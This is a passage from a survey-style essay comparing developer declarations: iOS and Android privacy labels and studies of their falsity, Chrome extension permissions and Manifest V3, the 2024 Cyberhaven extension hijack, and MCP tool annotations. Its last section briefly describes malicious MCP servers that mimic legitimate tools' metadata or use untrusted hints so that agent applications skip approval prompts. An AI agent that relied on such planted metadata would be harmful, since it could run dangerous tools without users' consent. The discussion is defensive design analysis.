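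A separate study, *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), examined the strongest claim a label can contain, that the app collects no data. Of the apps it covered, 22.2% made this claim, and 80.2% of those contained at least one tracking library. An app may include a library without using it, so network traffic is better evidence. Of the apps that claimed to collect no data, 68.6% sent data to a known tracking domain the first time they started.

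Xiao and colleagues also checked the purposes that developers gave. Their program pressed the buttons in each app for about three minutes, recorded the values that iOS functions returned to the app, and looked for the same values in the app's traffic. A classifier trained on 2,958 pieces of traffic sorted by hand then inferred why the app sent each item.

Of 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had privacy labels that did not match how the apps handled data. The label left out data in 3,281 apps, gave the wrong purpose for some data in 1,628, and gave only some of the purposes in 677. Some labels had more than one of these errors. The researchers had picked apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels already disagreed with their privacy policies, so the 67% doesn't describe the App Store as a whole. A program checked the labels, and most of the errors it found appear to be real. When people checked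 a random sample of apps by hand, 89% of the program's findings were right, but it had missed about 40% of the problems.

The newest measurement comes from Apple's Vision Pro headset, whose apps also carry labels. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) ran 324 apps for 20 minutes each. The headset accepts no scripted input, so they built a device that acted as a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard. Of the 247 apps that sent any traffic, 188 (76%) sent data that their developers had not properly disclosed. Those 188 were 58% of all the apps tested.

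These percentages combine failures in privacy policies, labels and privacy manifests, a newer declaration that Apple also introduced for iPhone apps. Xiong and colleagues don't give the share of apps with a wrong label, but labels accounted for 1,785 of the 3,452 individual failures. In 64 apps, the label directly contradicted the traffic. More than five years after Apple introduced labels, false ones were still easy to find, at least on a device with relatively few apps.

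### Comparing labels with privacy policies

Comparing an app's label with the developer's privacy policy takes less time and equipment than watching the app's traffic. Stopper and Caltrider (2023) made this comparison in *See No Evil*, a Mozilla Foundation report on 40 of the most popular apps on Google Play, half of them paid and half free. They gave 16 apps their lowest grade and only six an "OK". Mozilla reported that nearly 80% of the labels were false or misleading.

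A Google spokesperson told The Record that the report confused company-wide policies with developers' declarations about particular apps. Google has a point, because if one of a company's ten apps reads the user's location, the company's policy will mention location, and the labels of the other nine can truthfully leave it out.

*PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage et al., 2026) examined 7,770 popular mobile games and found that 64.9% shared a privacy policy with at least one other game. It also found discrepancies between label and policy in nearly 53% of the games and in 61% of 1,711 other popular apps, though some of these discrepancies must come from the shared policies.

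Silva and colleagues also examined the games' code, to which Google's objection does not apply because the code belongs to one app. The policies mentioned 66.8% of the sensitive data that the code could request, and the labels mentioned only 36.4%. Some of the labels' omissions may have been correct, because code that can request a location may never run or may never send the location anywhere. Still, these results do not support the idea that the labels were more accurate than the policies.

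Khatun and Bello compared the privacy labels and policies of 6,051 Android apps in August and September 2025, using a language model to extract the data that each policy mentioned. The two documents disagreed on 33% of disclosures about collecting data and 31% of those about sharing it, mostly because the label omitted something in the policy. More than 90% of apps had at least one disagreement, but that figure is sensitive to the model's errors because the method makes 28 comparisons per app (collecting and sharing in each of 14 categories). If the model misread only 5% of them, about three out of four apps whose labels and policies matched would still appear to have a disagreement.

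The best evidence on Google's labels again comes from running the apps. Arkalakis and colleagues, cited by Silva and colleagues, ran nearly 5,000 Android apps and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices in the Data safety section.

### False labels and mistaken ones

Measurements of label accuracy can't separate lies from mistakes, because a developer who hides tracking and one who doesn't know about it can produce the same label. Interviews and surveys help tell the two apart.

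Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 iOS developers think aloud while creating a privacy label for an app they had made themselves. One of the researchers, writing in Communications of the ACM, concluded that even developers who tried to be accurate had trouble. Few developers who volunteer to be watched are likely to lie on a label, so the study can show that honest mistakes happen but not what share of false labels they explain.

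Khedkar and colleagues surveyed 41 Android developers and read 172 online discussions among 642 others. The developers were generally confident that they knew what data their apps collected, but much less sure how to sort it into Google's categories. Of those surveyed, 37% did not sort their data into the categories at all. Some had concluded that they had nothing to declare, and one wrote, "My app is simple, so no need to care about this." This is carelessness more than confusion, but it doesn't look like deception. An earlier study by Khedkar and colleagues found that none of the 20 most downloaded apps on Google Play had a correct Data safety section, even though the companies behind them can presumably afford lawyers.

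*Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) reports that many popular apps declare too much data as well as too little. Over-reporting is good evidence of confusion, or at least of caution, because developers gain nothing by declaring data they don't collect. The paper also gives an example of how Google's own rules can confuse developers. Google's guide suggests that an app's label should reflect the permissions it uses, but Google also exempts some encrypted data, so the developers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, could arrive at different labels depending on which rule they followed.

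Developers can also publish false labels by following bad advice from the companies whose code they use. Xiao and colleagues found 18 popular SDKs whose makers had published advice on filling in Apple's label, and compared the advice with the SDKs' network traffic. The advice was incomplete, incorrect or vague for 14 of them. Flurry, an analytics SDK, collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its maker's guidance did not tell developers to declare location. AppsFlyer told developers that its SDK collected only approximate location, but its traffic contained exact coordinates.

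The Vision Pro study fits this explanation. Among the data flows that privacy policies omitted, only 9.1% went to the developer's own company. Xiong and colleagues wrote to the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies. Four developers had relied on what an SDK's maker had told them, and five thought their labels already covered the traffic. One argued that "Usage Data" covered a device identifier sent to Mixpanel, an analytics company, although Apple has a separate entry for device identifiers. The response rate was low, and developers who had lied on purpose would be among the least likely to answer.

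Some cases are harder to excuse. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps that used data for advertising although their developers had declared that it was for app functionality. They also found 169 apps that opened the phone's browser and attached personal data to the web address. Apple doesn't require developers to declare data collected while the user browses the open web, so using the browser may have let them avoid declaring it. One of these apps, from a Brazilian bank, attached the user's exact coordinates, which the bank's website then passed to nine domains, including LinkedIn's and Google's.

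Developers also have a reason to understate what they collect. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label lists sensitive information, so an honest developer may lose customers to one who falsely ticks "Data Not Collected". Most of the evidence suggests that ignorance about SDKs is the largest cause of false labels, but no study has measured what share were deliberately false.

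### Whether users notice and understand

An interview study of Apple's privacy labels, which *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) summarises, found that most users did not know the labels existed. Users also misunderstood the labels' terms, including headings such as "Data Used to Track You" and "Data Not Linked to You" and categories such as "identifiers" and "user content". Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues (2024) blame the labels' complexity, terminology and layout, and propose a new design.

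A better design would help users who look at labels, but it would not make the labels accurate. If an app labeled "Data Not Collected" sends data to Facebook, a user who understands and believes the label is worse off than one who never noticed it.

Labels can still influence developers through the few people who read them. John Gruber of Daring Fireball asked why so many developers, such as the American public broadcaster PBS, were changing their apps' practices if labels were useless. Fowler's column publicized a false label that Apple had left in its store. But he and the researchers had to test the apps to discover that labels were false, since even a careful reading of the labels would not have shown this.

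### The tracking prompt

From iOS 14.5, Apple partly enforced one heading of the label, the one on tracking. Its App Tracking Transparency policy requires an app to show a runtime prompt before it tracks the user. Unless the user agrees, iOS gives the app a row of zeros in place of the iPhone's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same user in different apps.

Koch and colleagues found 282 apps that sent other companies the row of zeros iOS supplies in place of the advertising identifier. Of these, 70 had not declared that they collected identifiers for tracking. Their labels were false, but this did not harm users, because iOS withheld the real identifier regardless of the label.

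The prompt protects only data that iOS can withhold. A company can still recognise a phone by fingerprinting, which means combining ordinary details such as its model, screen size and software version until few other phones match. *Uncovering Relationships between Android Developers, User Privacy, and Developer Willingness* (2026) notes that fingerprinting bypasses tracking controls, and that this may be why developers who knew it well were less likely to rank Apple above Android for privacy. Xiao and colleagues found that developers left device details like these out of their labels more often than any other data. One app sent 12 of them to a data broker with a record of the user's actions.

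### Privacy manifests

In 2023 Apple introduced the privacy manifest, a file named `PrivacyInfo.xcprivacy` that developers include in the app itself. Apple has required it since May 2024. Apple's *Privacy manifest files* lists its four parts:

- whether the app tracks the user
- the internet domains it uses for tracking
- the kinds of data it collects, and why
- the reasons for using certain iOS functions, which Apple calls required reason APIs

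SDK makers can include their own privacy manifests, and Xcode combines all the manifests into a report for the app's developer. Developers therefore no longer have to guess what the SDKs collect, which was the main cause of mistaken labels. However, the companies that wrote misleading guidance for the labels now write these manifests.

Apple can automatically detect a missing required reason by scanning an app's code for calls to the listed functions and checking whether the manifest gives a reason for them. It is much harder to tell whether a stated reason is true. Developers seem to fill in the part that can be checked automatically. Of the 324 Vision Pro apps, only 84 contained a manifest. All 84 had the section on required reasons, but only 30 listed any kinds of data they collected.

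The list of tracking domains goes further, because iOS acts on it. Suppose the backup app contains an advertising SDK that sends data to one domain, while the app uploads the user's files to another. The developer declares the advertising domain:

```xml
<key>NSPrivacyTracking</key>
<true/>
<key>NSPrivacyTrackingDomains</key>
<array>
    <string>tracking.ads.example</string>
</array>
```

The app shows the tracking prompt, and the user refuses. When the SDK then tries to contact `tracking.ads.example`, iOS blocks the request and returns an error to the app. The uploads to `backup.example` continue, because that domain is not on the list. If the user had agreed, both connections would have worked. If the developer had left the list empty, the SDK could have contacted the advertising domain even after the refusal. It would have received zeros for the identifier, but it could still have sent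 enough details for fingerprinting.

An Android developer must declare a permission in the manifest to get the access it grants. Adding an entry to Apple's list of declared trackers removes access instead, so a dishonest developer benefits from leaving it out. Apple can enforce the list exactly as written and still fail to block an undeclared tracker.

Honest companies list their tracking domains. AppMetrica's *App privacy in the App Store*, the documentation for an analytics SDK, tells developers to declare tracking and names separate domains for that traffic. Separating tracking from other traffic takes some care. In *NSPrivacyTrackingDomains*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer whose tracking and login pages shared a parent domain asked whether declaring the tracking address would also block logins for users who refused tracking.

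Xiong and colleagues found that 23 of the 84 Vision Pro apps with a manifest contacted known tracking domains, although their developers had declared that they did not track users. Some of these developers may have followed the rules. Apple defines tracking as linking an app's data with other companies' data for advertising, or passing it to data brokers, so an app can use a service such as Mixpanel just to count its own users without tracking them. If an app did track people under such a declaration, iOS did not block its connections, because it blocks only the domains the developer lists.

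## Browser extension permissions from 2012 to Manifest V3 and after

Browser extension developers have mostly declared too much, whereas Apple's list of tracking domains fails when a developer leaves something out. A Chrome developer can name the websites an extension needs, or write `<all_urls>` in the manifest and get access to all sites. Many of the vulnerable extensions that Carlini and colleagues reviewed in 2012 had access to all sites. Google has since offered developers narrower permissions and let users restrict an extension's access. Manifest V3, the third version of the manifest format, also removed some of the abilities extensions had.

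### Requesting less

Suppose the backup extension saves copies of web pages. Its developer could request every website at installation, or write this:

```json
"permissions": ["activeTab", "scripting"],
"optional_host_permissions": ["https://*/*"]
```

The first line covers pages that the user saves by hand. `scripting` lets the extension run code in a page, but only in pages it can already access. `activeTab` gives the extension access to the current tab's page when the user invokes the extension, for example by clicking its button. According to Google, that access lasts until the user closes the tab or navigates it elsewhere, so an attacker who had taken over the extension would have to wait for a click. Chrome shows no warning for `activeTab` at installation. As with the access control gadgets of Roesner and colleagues, the user's click both requests the feature and grants the access.

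The second line is an optional permission, which Chrome does not grant at installation. The extension requests this wider access only if the user later turns on automatic saving of every page, and Chrome then prompts the user to approve it.

`activeTab` limits when and where an extension can read, but the developer still decides what happens to the data. Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions* reports a 2026 study by Incogni, a company that sells privacy services. According to the study, Grammarly and QuillBot both required `activeTab` and `scripting` and collected website content and personal communications.

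Developers choose whether to use these narrower options. Google (2018) announced in October that, from Chrome 70, users could also restrict the websites on which an extension runs. They could set a custom list of sites or make the extension wait for a click (quoted in Mozilla, 2018). A user can therefore reduce a developer's `<all_urls>` to something close to `activeTab`.

The setting protects only people who find it. At a developer event in 2020, Google's extensions team said that a future version of Chrome would no longer grant host permissions at installation by default. Vincent (2023), in *Default host permission grants during installation*, was still asking the team for an update more than two years later. Mozilla tried a similar default for Manifest V3 extensions in Firefox but dropped it in 2024 with Firefox 127, which grants extensions access to their declared sites at installation.

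Google also used its store rules to limit extension permissions. Google (2019) advised developers to list their extensions' permissions and switch to narrower ones where possible. From 15 October 2019, it would reject or remove extensions that broke the new policy.

### Warnings, and what happens when an update adds one

Chrome shows users warnings for some manifest entries but not others. Requesting access to every website triggers a warning that the extension can read and change all the user's data on the websites they visit. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, Chrome also omits a warning if a broader one covers it. For example, the `tabs` permission normally has its own warning, but Chrome doesn't show it if the extension also requests `<all_urls>`.

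In *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022) object that Chrome warns users about an extension that displays notifications but not about the permissions to watch and block network traffic. Those permissions work only on sites the extension can access. Chrome does warn users about that access, but the warning doesn't tell them that the extension can intercept traffic there.

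If an update adds a permission with a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission. Lobanov (2025), in *Extension new permissions*, asked whether this applies to every new permission. Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team replied that it applies to most permissions with a warning, unless the user has already consented to something broader. This exception is safer than Android's silent grants within a permission group, because there the new permission may allow something quite different from the old one.

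Developers can lose users when an update requests more permissions. *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes Maddock's update to an extension for watching videos with friends. He needed Chrome to allow two pop-up windows on his own website, but the permission that controls pop-ups also covers cookies, location, the microphone and the camera. Chrome disabled the extension and displayed a warning about the broad permission, and 50,000 users left within days, compared with about 700 on a normal day. Maddock made the permission optional, but lost more users during the 12 hours Google took to approve the change.

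He thought most of the people he lost had probably stopped using the extension long before and noticed it only when Chrome asked them to consent again. Re-consent therefore also cleared out forgotten extensions, which is useful. The rule protects users from extensions that ask for more over time, but it also rewards developers for requesting permissions before they need them. A developer who expects to need a permission next year can avoid losing users by requesting it at the first installation, much as Android developers could in 2011.

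Maddock also had to give Google a written reason for each permission. He suggested showing these reasons to users, though he admitted that developers could write misleading ones.

### How Manifest V3 filters network requests

Google announced Manifest V3 in October 2018 and released a beta version in December 2020. Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024) lists the aims of Manifest V3 as improving security, privacy, performance and trustworthiness while preserving existing functions. The most disputed change concerned ad blockers.

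Under Manifest V2, ad blockers used the `webRequest` API. Before fetching a page, image or script, Chrome sent the details of the request to the extension and waited. The extension compared the address with a list of known advertisers and told Chrome to continue or cancel. An extension with this access to every site could see everything the user loaded.

Manifest V3 replaces this method for ordinary extensions with `declarativeNetRequest`. The developer writes rules such as this one, and Chrome carries them out:

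```json
{ "id": 1,
  "action": { "type": "block" },
  "condition": { "urlFilter": "||tracking.ads.example^",
                 "resourceTypes": ["script", "image"] } }
```

The rule blocks scripts and images from `tracking.ads.example` and its subdomains. Chrome checks each request against the rules, so the extension doesn't need to run code or receive the URLs the user visits. An extension that only blocks requests this way needs no host permissions.

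Apple's list of tracking domains works on the same principle, but ad blocker developers, unlike app developers, want their lists to be as complete as possible. A declaration that removes access is reliable when the developer who writes it wants that access removed.

Under Manifest V3, an extension with the right host permissions can still use `webRequest` to observe traffic, although it can no longer use it to block requests. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) examined the manifests of 119,152 Chrome and 37,631 Firefox extensions in March 2024. Of those with the `declarativeNetRequest` permission, 67.9% also had access to all websites, and 14.5% had both that access and the `webRequest` permission. Users of extensions with access to all websites gain little privacy in practice from `declarativeNetRequest`, because an extension that can read every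 page has little need to inspect requests.

Google also replaced background pages, which could run for as long as the browser was open, with service workers. Chrome starts a service worker when the extension has something to do and stops it when it is idle, which frees memory.

### Code from outside the package

Before Manifest V3, an extension could download and run code from its developer's server. Google's reviewers might approve a harmless package whose behaviour changed the next day, without an update. Manifest V3 bans remotely hosted code, and developers have to include all of an extension's program code in the package they submit. Reviewers therefore see the same code that users run. (Chrome makes an exception for user-script managers, whose purpose is to run scripts the user has chosen, and requires users to switch this on.)

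The ban on remotely hosted code also helps outside researchers. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues searched extensions' code for the functions it called, so they could not analyse code that an extension fetched later.

A reviewer who has all of an extension's code may still not know what it will do, because the extension can download data, such as a list of websites. A developer can write code that does nothing suspicious until it receives a particular list.

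### Retiring Manifest V2

Google originally planned to complete the change by January 2023. According to Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024), in *Work-in-Progress*, less than 5% of extensions had moved before Google paused the process in 2023. By March 2024, 49.5% of the Chrome extensions in the cookie study still used Manifest V2. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records the steps that followed the beta:

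| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Google's store stops accepting new public extensions that use V2 |
| June 2022 | The store stops accepting new private ones |
| June 2024 | Pre-release versions of Chrome begin warning people who have V2 extensions |
| October 2024 | Google begins disabling V2 extensions in the ordinary version of Chrome |
| March 2025 | Chrome disables V2 extensions by default for everyone, but users can turn them back on |
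| July 2025 | With Chrome 138, users lose that option |
| August 2026 | Google removes all remaining V2 extensions from the store |

Companies could keep V2 extensions running through an administrator's setting until Chrome 139. A few individuals kept them running longer with hidden browser flags. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* reported that Chrome 150, due on 30 June 2026, would remove the last important flag. TechSpot noted that Edge and Opera would also lose V2 extensions, because Google's developers removed support from Chromium, the code all three browsers share. V2 extensions already installed on Chrome 138 or earlier remain but receive no updates.

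### The case for the change and the case against it

Google had good reason to worry about extensions. *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) cites a May 2020 report that identified 111 malicious extensions, which gathered passwords, screenshots and browsing histories and had more than 32 million downloads. An ad blocker that never sees the user's traffic cannot leak it, even if its developer is dishonest or an attacker takes over the extension.

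*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, collects several objections to Manifest V3 from developers of ad blockers. Rules written in advance are less flexible than code when advertisers change their methods. Google limited the number of rules, and an ad blocker might work less well if the user ran several such extensions at once. AdGuard's developers also feared that stopping the service worker would put ad blockers into "a kind of sleep mode" and let advertisements flicker onto the page. They doubted the performance argument too, and an earlier experiment by Borgolte and Feamster supports them because it found that the old ad blockers did not significantly slow the browser.

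*Privacy vs. Profit* gives the limits as 30,000 rules per extension and 330,000 for all extensions combined. Google guarantees each extension its 30,000, and extensions that need more draw on a shared pool of 300,000, so the per-extension limit is less strict than it appears. After developers complained, Google also raised some limits and changed how long service workers can run.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, develops Privacy Badger, an extension designed to learn which companies track people by observing what they load. Fixed rules cannot do this, because the browser applies them without involving the extension. The EFF argued in 2019 that the plan for Manifest V3 would do little for security, since malicious extensions are mostly built to read data and could still do so. In December 2021 it published Daly Barnett's article "Chrome Users Beware: Manifest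 V3 Is Deceitful and Threatening". The EFF also said that Google had a conflict of interest because it makes the leading browser and is one of the largest sellers of online advertising.

Google's conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't settle whether the design is good. The security objection is stronger, because an extension that can no longer block requests can still observe them and so spy on users. Google's design does help people who install a blocker without host permissions, since blockers that relied on `webRequest` needed those permissions.

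Mozilla chose to support both methods in Firefox. Extensions can use `declarativeNetRequest` and can still intercept and block requests themselves, and Mozilla has no announced plan to retire Manifest V2. Firefox users therefore get more capable blockers but have to trust their developers with more access.

Not every ad-blocker developer remained opposed. Google's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* quotes AdGuard's Andrey Meshkov, who hoped that ad blockers would "be able to continue being up to the task". Google chose the quotation, but AdGuard had also put real work into a Manifest V3 version.

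### How well the new ad blockers work

The Frankfurt researchers tested Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin, four ad blockers with versions for both Manifest V2 and Manifest V3. The Manifest V3 version of uBlock Origin is called uBlock Origin Lite. In late 2024 they used automated copies of Chrome to visit 114 websites, ten times each, with one ad blocker or none. They counted the advertisements and trackers on each page and compared the counts with those from the browser without an ad blocker.

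The Manifest V3 versions of the ad blockers blocked an average of 0.04 fewer advertisements per page and 1.62 more trackers, and neither difference was statistically significant. The new version of Stands blocked 26.1 trackers, up from 20.0. Using all four new ad blockers together did not make them less effective, although some developers had feared it would. The clearest drawback was that the new versions more often left a visible empty space where an advertisement had been. This happened only in the Manifest V3 version in 14 of 100 pairs of screenshots, and only in the older version in two.

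These results suggest that Manifest V3 did not break ordinary ad blocking. However, the researchers tested only home pages, default settings and display advertisements, and they excluded websites that try to detect and defeat ad blockers. Code that adapts to each request should have its greatest advantage over fixed rules on those sites. The study also couldn't test what expert users lose without uBlock Origin's custom controls.

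### Requests that are still too broad

Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues made the largest measurement of unnecessary extension permissions. They downloaded 136,018 extensions from Google's store in December 2019 and flagged those that requested a permission their code never used, much as Stowaway had done for Android apps.

By this measure, 59.2% of the extensions requested too much, compared with about a third of the Android apps. Of the 18,991 extensions with permission to use cookies, 12,174 never did, and 10,667 of the 15,602 with `webRequest` never used it. Some of this looks like confusion. Developers often requested `tabs`, perhaps because its name suggests that an extension needs it to work with tabs at all, but more than 80 of the related functions and events work without it.

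The true figure could be lower than 59.2%, because the method missed hidden or downloaded code that might have used a permission. But the figure also leaves out the most powerful kind of overbroad request, because the researchers counted any extension that requested only website access as compliant, however many sites it requested. An extension that changes the colour of one site could request access to every site on the web and still be counted as compliant.

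The 2024 study of cookies found that 35.2% of the Chrome and Firefox extensions it examined declared broad host permissions, and that 54.8% of those with permission to use cookies could reach every cookie in the browser. It didn't establish how many needed this access. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) applied a narrower test to 101,414 Chrome extensions from 2022 and found that 12,576 (12%) could insert scripts into any page. Fifty-five of these had at least half a million users.

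Even careful developers sometimes have no narrower permission to request, because the permission that lets an extension change a page's colours also lets it read the text. *I have no idea how to make it safer*, an interview study of 21 extension developers, found that they often recognised the risks of their extensions but lacked the knowledge and resources to reduce them.

Extensions can also gain access that their manifests don't mention. If a user has let a map website see their location, an extension running on that site can use the website's permission to get the location too. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues found 13,217 extensions whose code called protected functions without the matching permission, and about a fifth of them tried to get the user's location. Many of these attempts fail.

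### What users understand about extensions

Kariryaa and colleagues surveyed 353 people who used browser extensions. About a third remembered seeing a permission dialog like Chrome's. Although 85% of the participants used an ad blocker, 40% said that an installed ad blocker could not read the passwords people type into websites, and most of the rest didn't know. Ad blockers generally could read them, because they commonly had access to all pages.

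When asked about extensions in general, 54% of respondents thought an extension could read usernames and passwords and store them on an outside server. People seemed to judge an extension by its purpose. An ad blocker appears to handle only ads, but it uses the same permission as a password manager, which obviously handles passwords.

The researchers built an extension and then showed each participant its installation dialog from Chrome, Firefox or Safari. Participants had already judged whether an extension could do five things that the permissions allowed, and they judged the same five again after seeing the dialog. Each correct answer added a point and each wrong one subtracted a point, so scores ran from −5 to 5.

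| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before seeing a dialog | 1.69 |
| After Safari's | 1.29 |
| After Firefox's | 2.16 |
| After Chrome's | 2.60 |

Safari's score is surprising because its dialog was the only one that mentioned passwords and credit cards. The explanation may be that four of the five actions participants were asked about involved blocking or changing something, such as replacing the advertisements on a page. Safari's dialog described only what the extension could read, while Chrome's used the words "read and change". Participants who took Safari's wording literally would have ruled out four things the extension could do. A vivid example helps people understand one danger but may also lead them to think it is the only one.

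The sample was young and well educated and included many people with a computing background, so other users probably know less. They also have little reason to study the warning, since 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to all websites. Warnings were about as common on Android in 2011.

### The hijacked updates of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a company that sells software to prevent data leaks, received an email that appeared to come from Google and claimed that the company's Chrome extension broke the store's rules and might be removed. A link in the email led to a genuine Google page that asked the employee to let an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" manage the company's extensions in the store, and the employee agreed. According to Cyberhaven, the attackers never got a password, and two-factor authentication did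 not stop them, because the employee had authorised the application through Google's normal procedure.

The attackers used this access to publish a new version of Cyberhaven's extension, which had around 400,000 users. The new version passed Google's review and was available for about 25 hours, over Christmas Day. Chrome installed it automatically in browsers that checked for updates during that time. The new code contacted the attackers' server for instructions and collected login data, mainly for Facebook advertising accounts. Researchers soon linked the campaign to about 35 extensions with some 2.6 million users in total.

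A similar attack had happened in 2017, when attackers took over eight extensions with more than 4.8 million users in total and stole login credentials, according to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*. The paper argues that permissions still help in such cases, since a hijacker cannot change the manifest and has to work within the existing permissions. In fact, an attacker who can publish an update can also upload a new manifest, but if it requests more permissions, Chrome disables the extension and shows a warning until the user consents again.

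Cyberhaven's users had no such protection, because the extension already had the access that the attackers wanted. Users had granted that access to Cyberhaven, but Chrome attaches permissions to the extension, not to whoever controls it. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) explains that each extension's identifier comes from its publisher's cryptographic key and stays the same across updates. Chrome therefore treated the attackers' version as the next release of an extension that users had approved. Selling an extension to a new owner can transfer access in the same way.

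The ban on remote code didn't prevent the attack either, because the attackers put their code in the package and fetched only instructions from their server. Narrow host permissions, or a setting that made the extension wait for a click, would have reduced the harm, but a data-protection product that has to watch every site could hardly work with either.

### Firefox puts data collection in the manifest

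Permissions do not restrict how an extension uses the data it can read, and store rules have mostly done that instead. VentureBeat's *Google will change how Chrome extensions access data in 2021* (2020) lists Google's main restrictions: developers must use data for the user's benefit and the extension's stated purpose, and may not sell it or use it for personalised advertising. Google's *Chrome Extensions*, a later policy update, adds that an extension's behaviour must match the descriptions in its store listing and the developer's account.

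Mozilla has moved part of this into the manifest. Since 3 November 2025, developers of new Firefox extensions have had to declare what personal data their extensions collect or send elsewhere, and Mozilla planned to extend the rule to all extensions during 2026. The backup extension would need an entry like this:

```json
"browser_specific_settings": {
  "gecko": {
    "data_collection_permissions": {
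      "required": ["websiteContent"],
      "optional": ["technicalAndInteraction"]
    }
  }
}
```

A developer who collects no data writes `none` under `required`. Firefox lists the required types alongside the extension's permissions in the installation prompt, and a user who objects to them can cancel the installation. The user can refuse the optional types and still keep the extension.

Showing the data declaration in Firefox's permission prompt solves one problem of Apple's and Google's privacy labels, which most people never see because they are on a store page. But users can't tell from the prompt which lines Firefox enforces. Firefox keeps an extension from reading pages on any site the developer leaves out of the host permissions. An extension whose developer leaves `websiteContent` out of the data declaration can still upload every page it is allowed to read, and only a reviewer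 or researcher who examines its code or traffic is likely to notice.

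## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol, 2025 and 2026

Firefox enforces some of the declarations in its installation prompt and takes others on trust, whereas an agent application has to take all of a tool's annotations on trust. The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol introduced these annotations to describe whether a tool is, for example, read-only or destructive (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

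### The four hints

A tool's annotations can hold a display title and four true-or-false values, which the protocol calls hints. If the developer leaves out a hint, the application should assume its default value.

| Hint | Meaning | Default | What an application may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | If true, the tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog if true |
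| `destructiveHint` | If true, the tool may delete or overwrite things; if false, it only adds to them | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | If true, repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry a failed call if true |
| `openWorldHint` | If true, the tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does; if false, it works in a closed domain, as a memory tool does | true | Check the tool's output for untrusted content if true |

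The definitions come from the Model Context Protocol schema, where the destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. The examples in the last column come from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* by Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), a post on the protocol's blog.

Suppose the backup tool uploads new files, never replaces old copies and skips files that the backup service already has. A complete and honest set of hints would be:

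```json
"annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false,
                 "idempotentHint": true, "openWorldHint": true }
```

A tool that steals documents could truthfully carry the same four values, because it copies files without deleting them. An application that warned users only about destructive tools would run both without a warning.

All four defaults are cautious. An application that follows them treats a tool without annotations as one that changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. Setting a hint can therefore only confirm the worst case or make the tool look safer. On Android, by contrast, an app with an empty manifest gets the least access, and each permission line can only add to it.

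### What an untrusted hint is for

When MCP's developers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the hints would be very useful if they could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, and especially those describing how a tool operates.

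The cautious defaults make Hosmer's position strong. If an application already assumes the worst about a tool, an untrusted `"destructiveHint": true` adds nothing, and the application can't safely believe an untrusted `"readOnlyHint": true`. Untrusted hints would help only an application that ignores the defaults, since a warning from an untrusted server is still better than none.

Hosmer was probably right about the title too, because users may rely on it when they approve a call. Hungerford and colleagues consider the title useful even from an untrusted server, on the grounds that the worst outcome is a bad display name. But according to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), a malicious server can intercept requests meant for a legitimate tool by offering one with closely matching metadata.

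As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint and required applications to distrust hints unless they came from a trusted server, but let each application choose how far to rely on them. A note in the schema adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

This rule depends on how an application decides which servers to trust. A company that runs its own tool servers behind a login has good reason to believe their hints, while someone who installs an unfamiliar server from the internet has very little. Yet Hungerford and colleagues report that most applications treat any installed server as trusted. Users who install a server therefore approve all its hints, probably without knowing that hints exist. Android's original system similarly had users make one lasting decision at installation, although it listed the permissions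 first. As of March 2026, no MCP application showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them.

The hints themselves have stayed the same. The latest revision dates from July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to annotations. In November, Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) set the next revision for 30 March 2027. Maintainers must finish and merge any proposal for that revision by about mid-January 2027.

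Anyone can suggest changes to the hints to the Tool Annotations Interest Group. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the group dates from 20 April 2026 and is led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. It makes recommendations but cannot change the specification, and it had no meeting schedule when the charter was written. Its first agenda had four draft proposals, including one by Morrow and Reichel for annotations about trust and data sensitivity. WebMCP, a related system for web pages, already has a hint for untrusted output, according to Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface*.

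### A false, missing or changed entry

Both a permission and a privacy label are declarations by a developer, as a hint is, but errors in them have different consequences.

| | Android permission | Privacy label | Tool hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | An unneeded permission gives the app access it has no use for | The app works as before, and the user may believe something untrue | The tool works as before, and the application may skip a prompt |
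| Missing entry | The app's call fails | The app appears not to collect the data | The application should assume the worst |
| Entry changed by an update | Android asks the user about a new permission, unless the user has already granted one in the same group | The store page changes, and nobody asks the user | The server's list of tools changes, and nobody has to ask the user |

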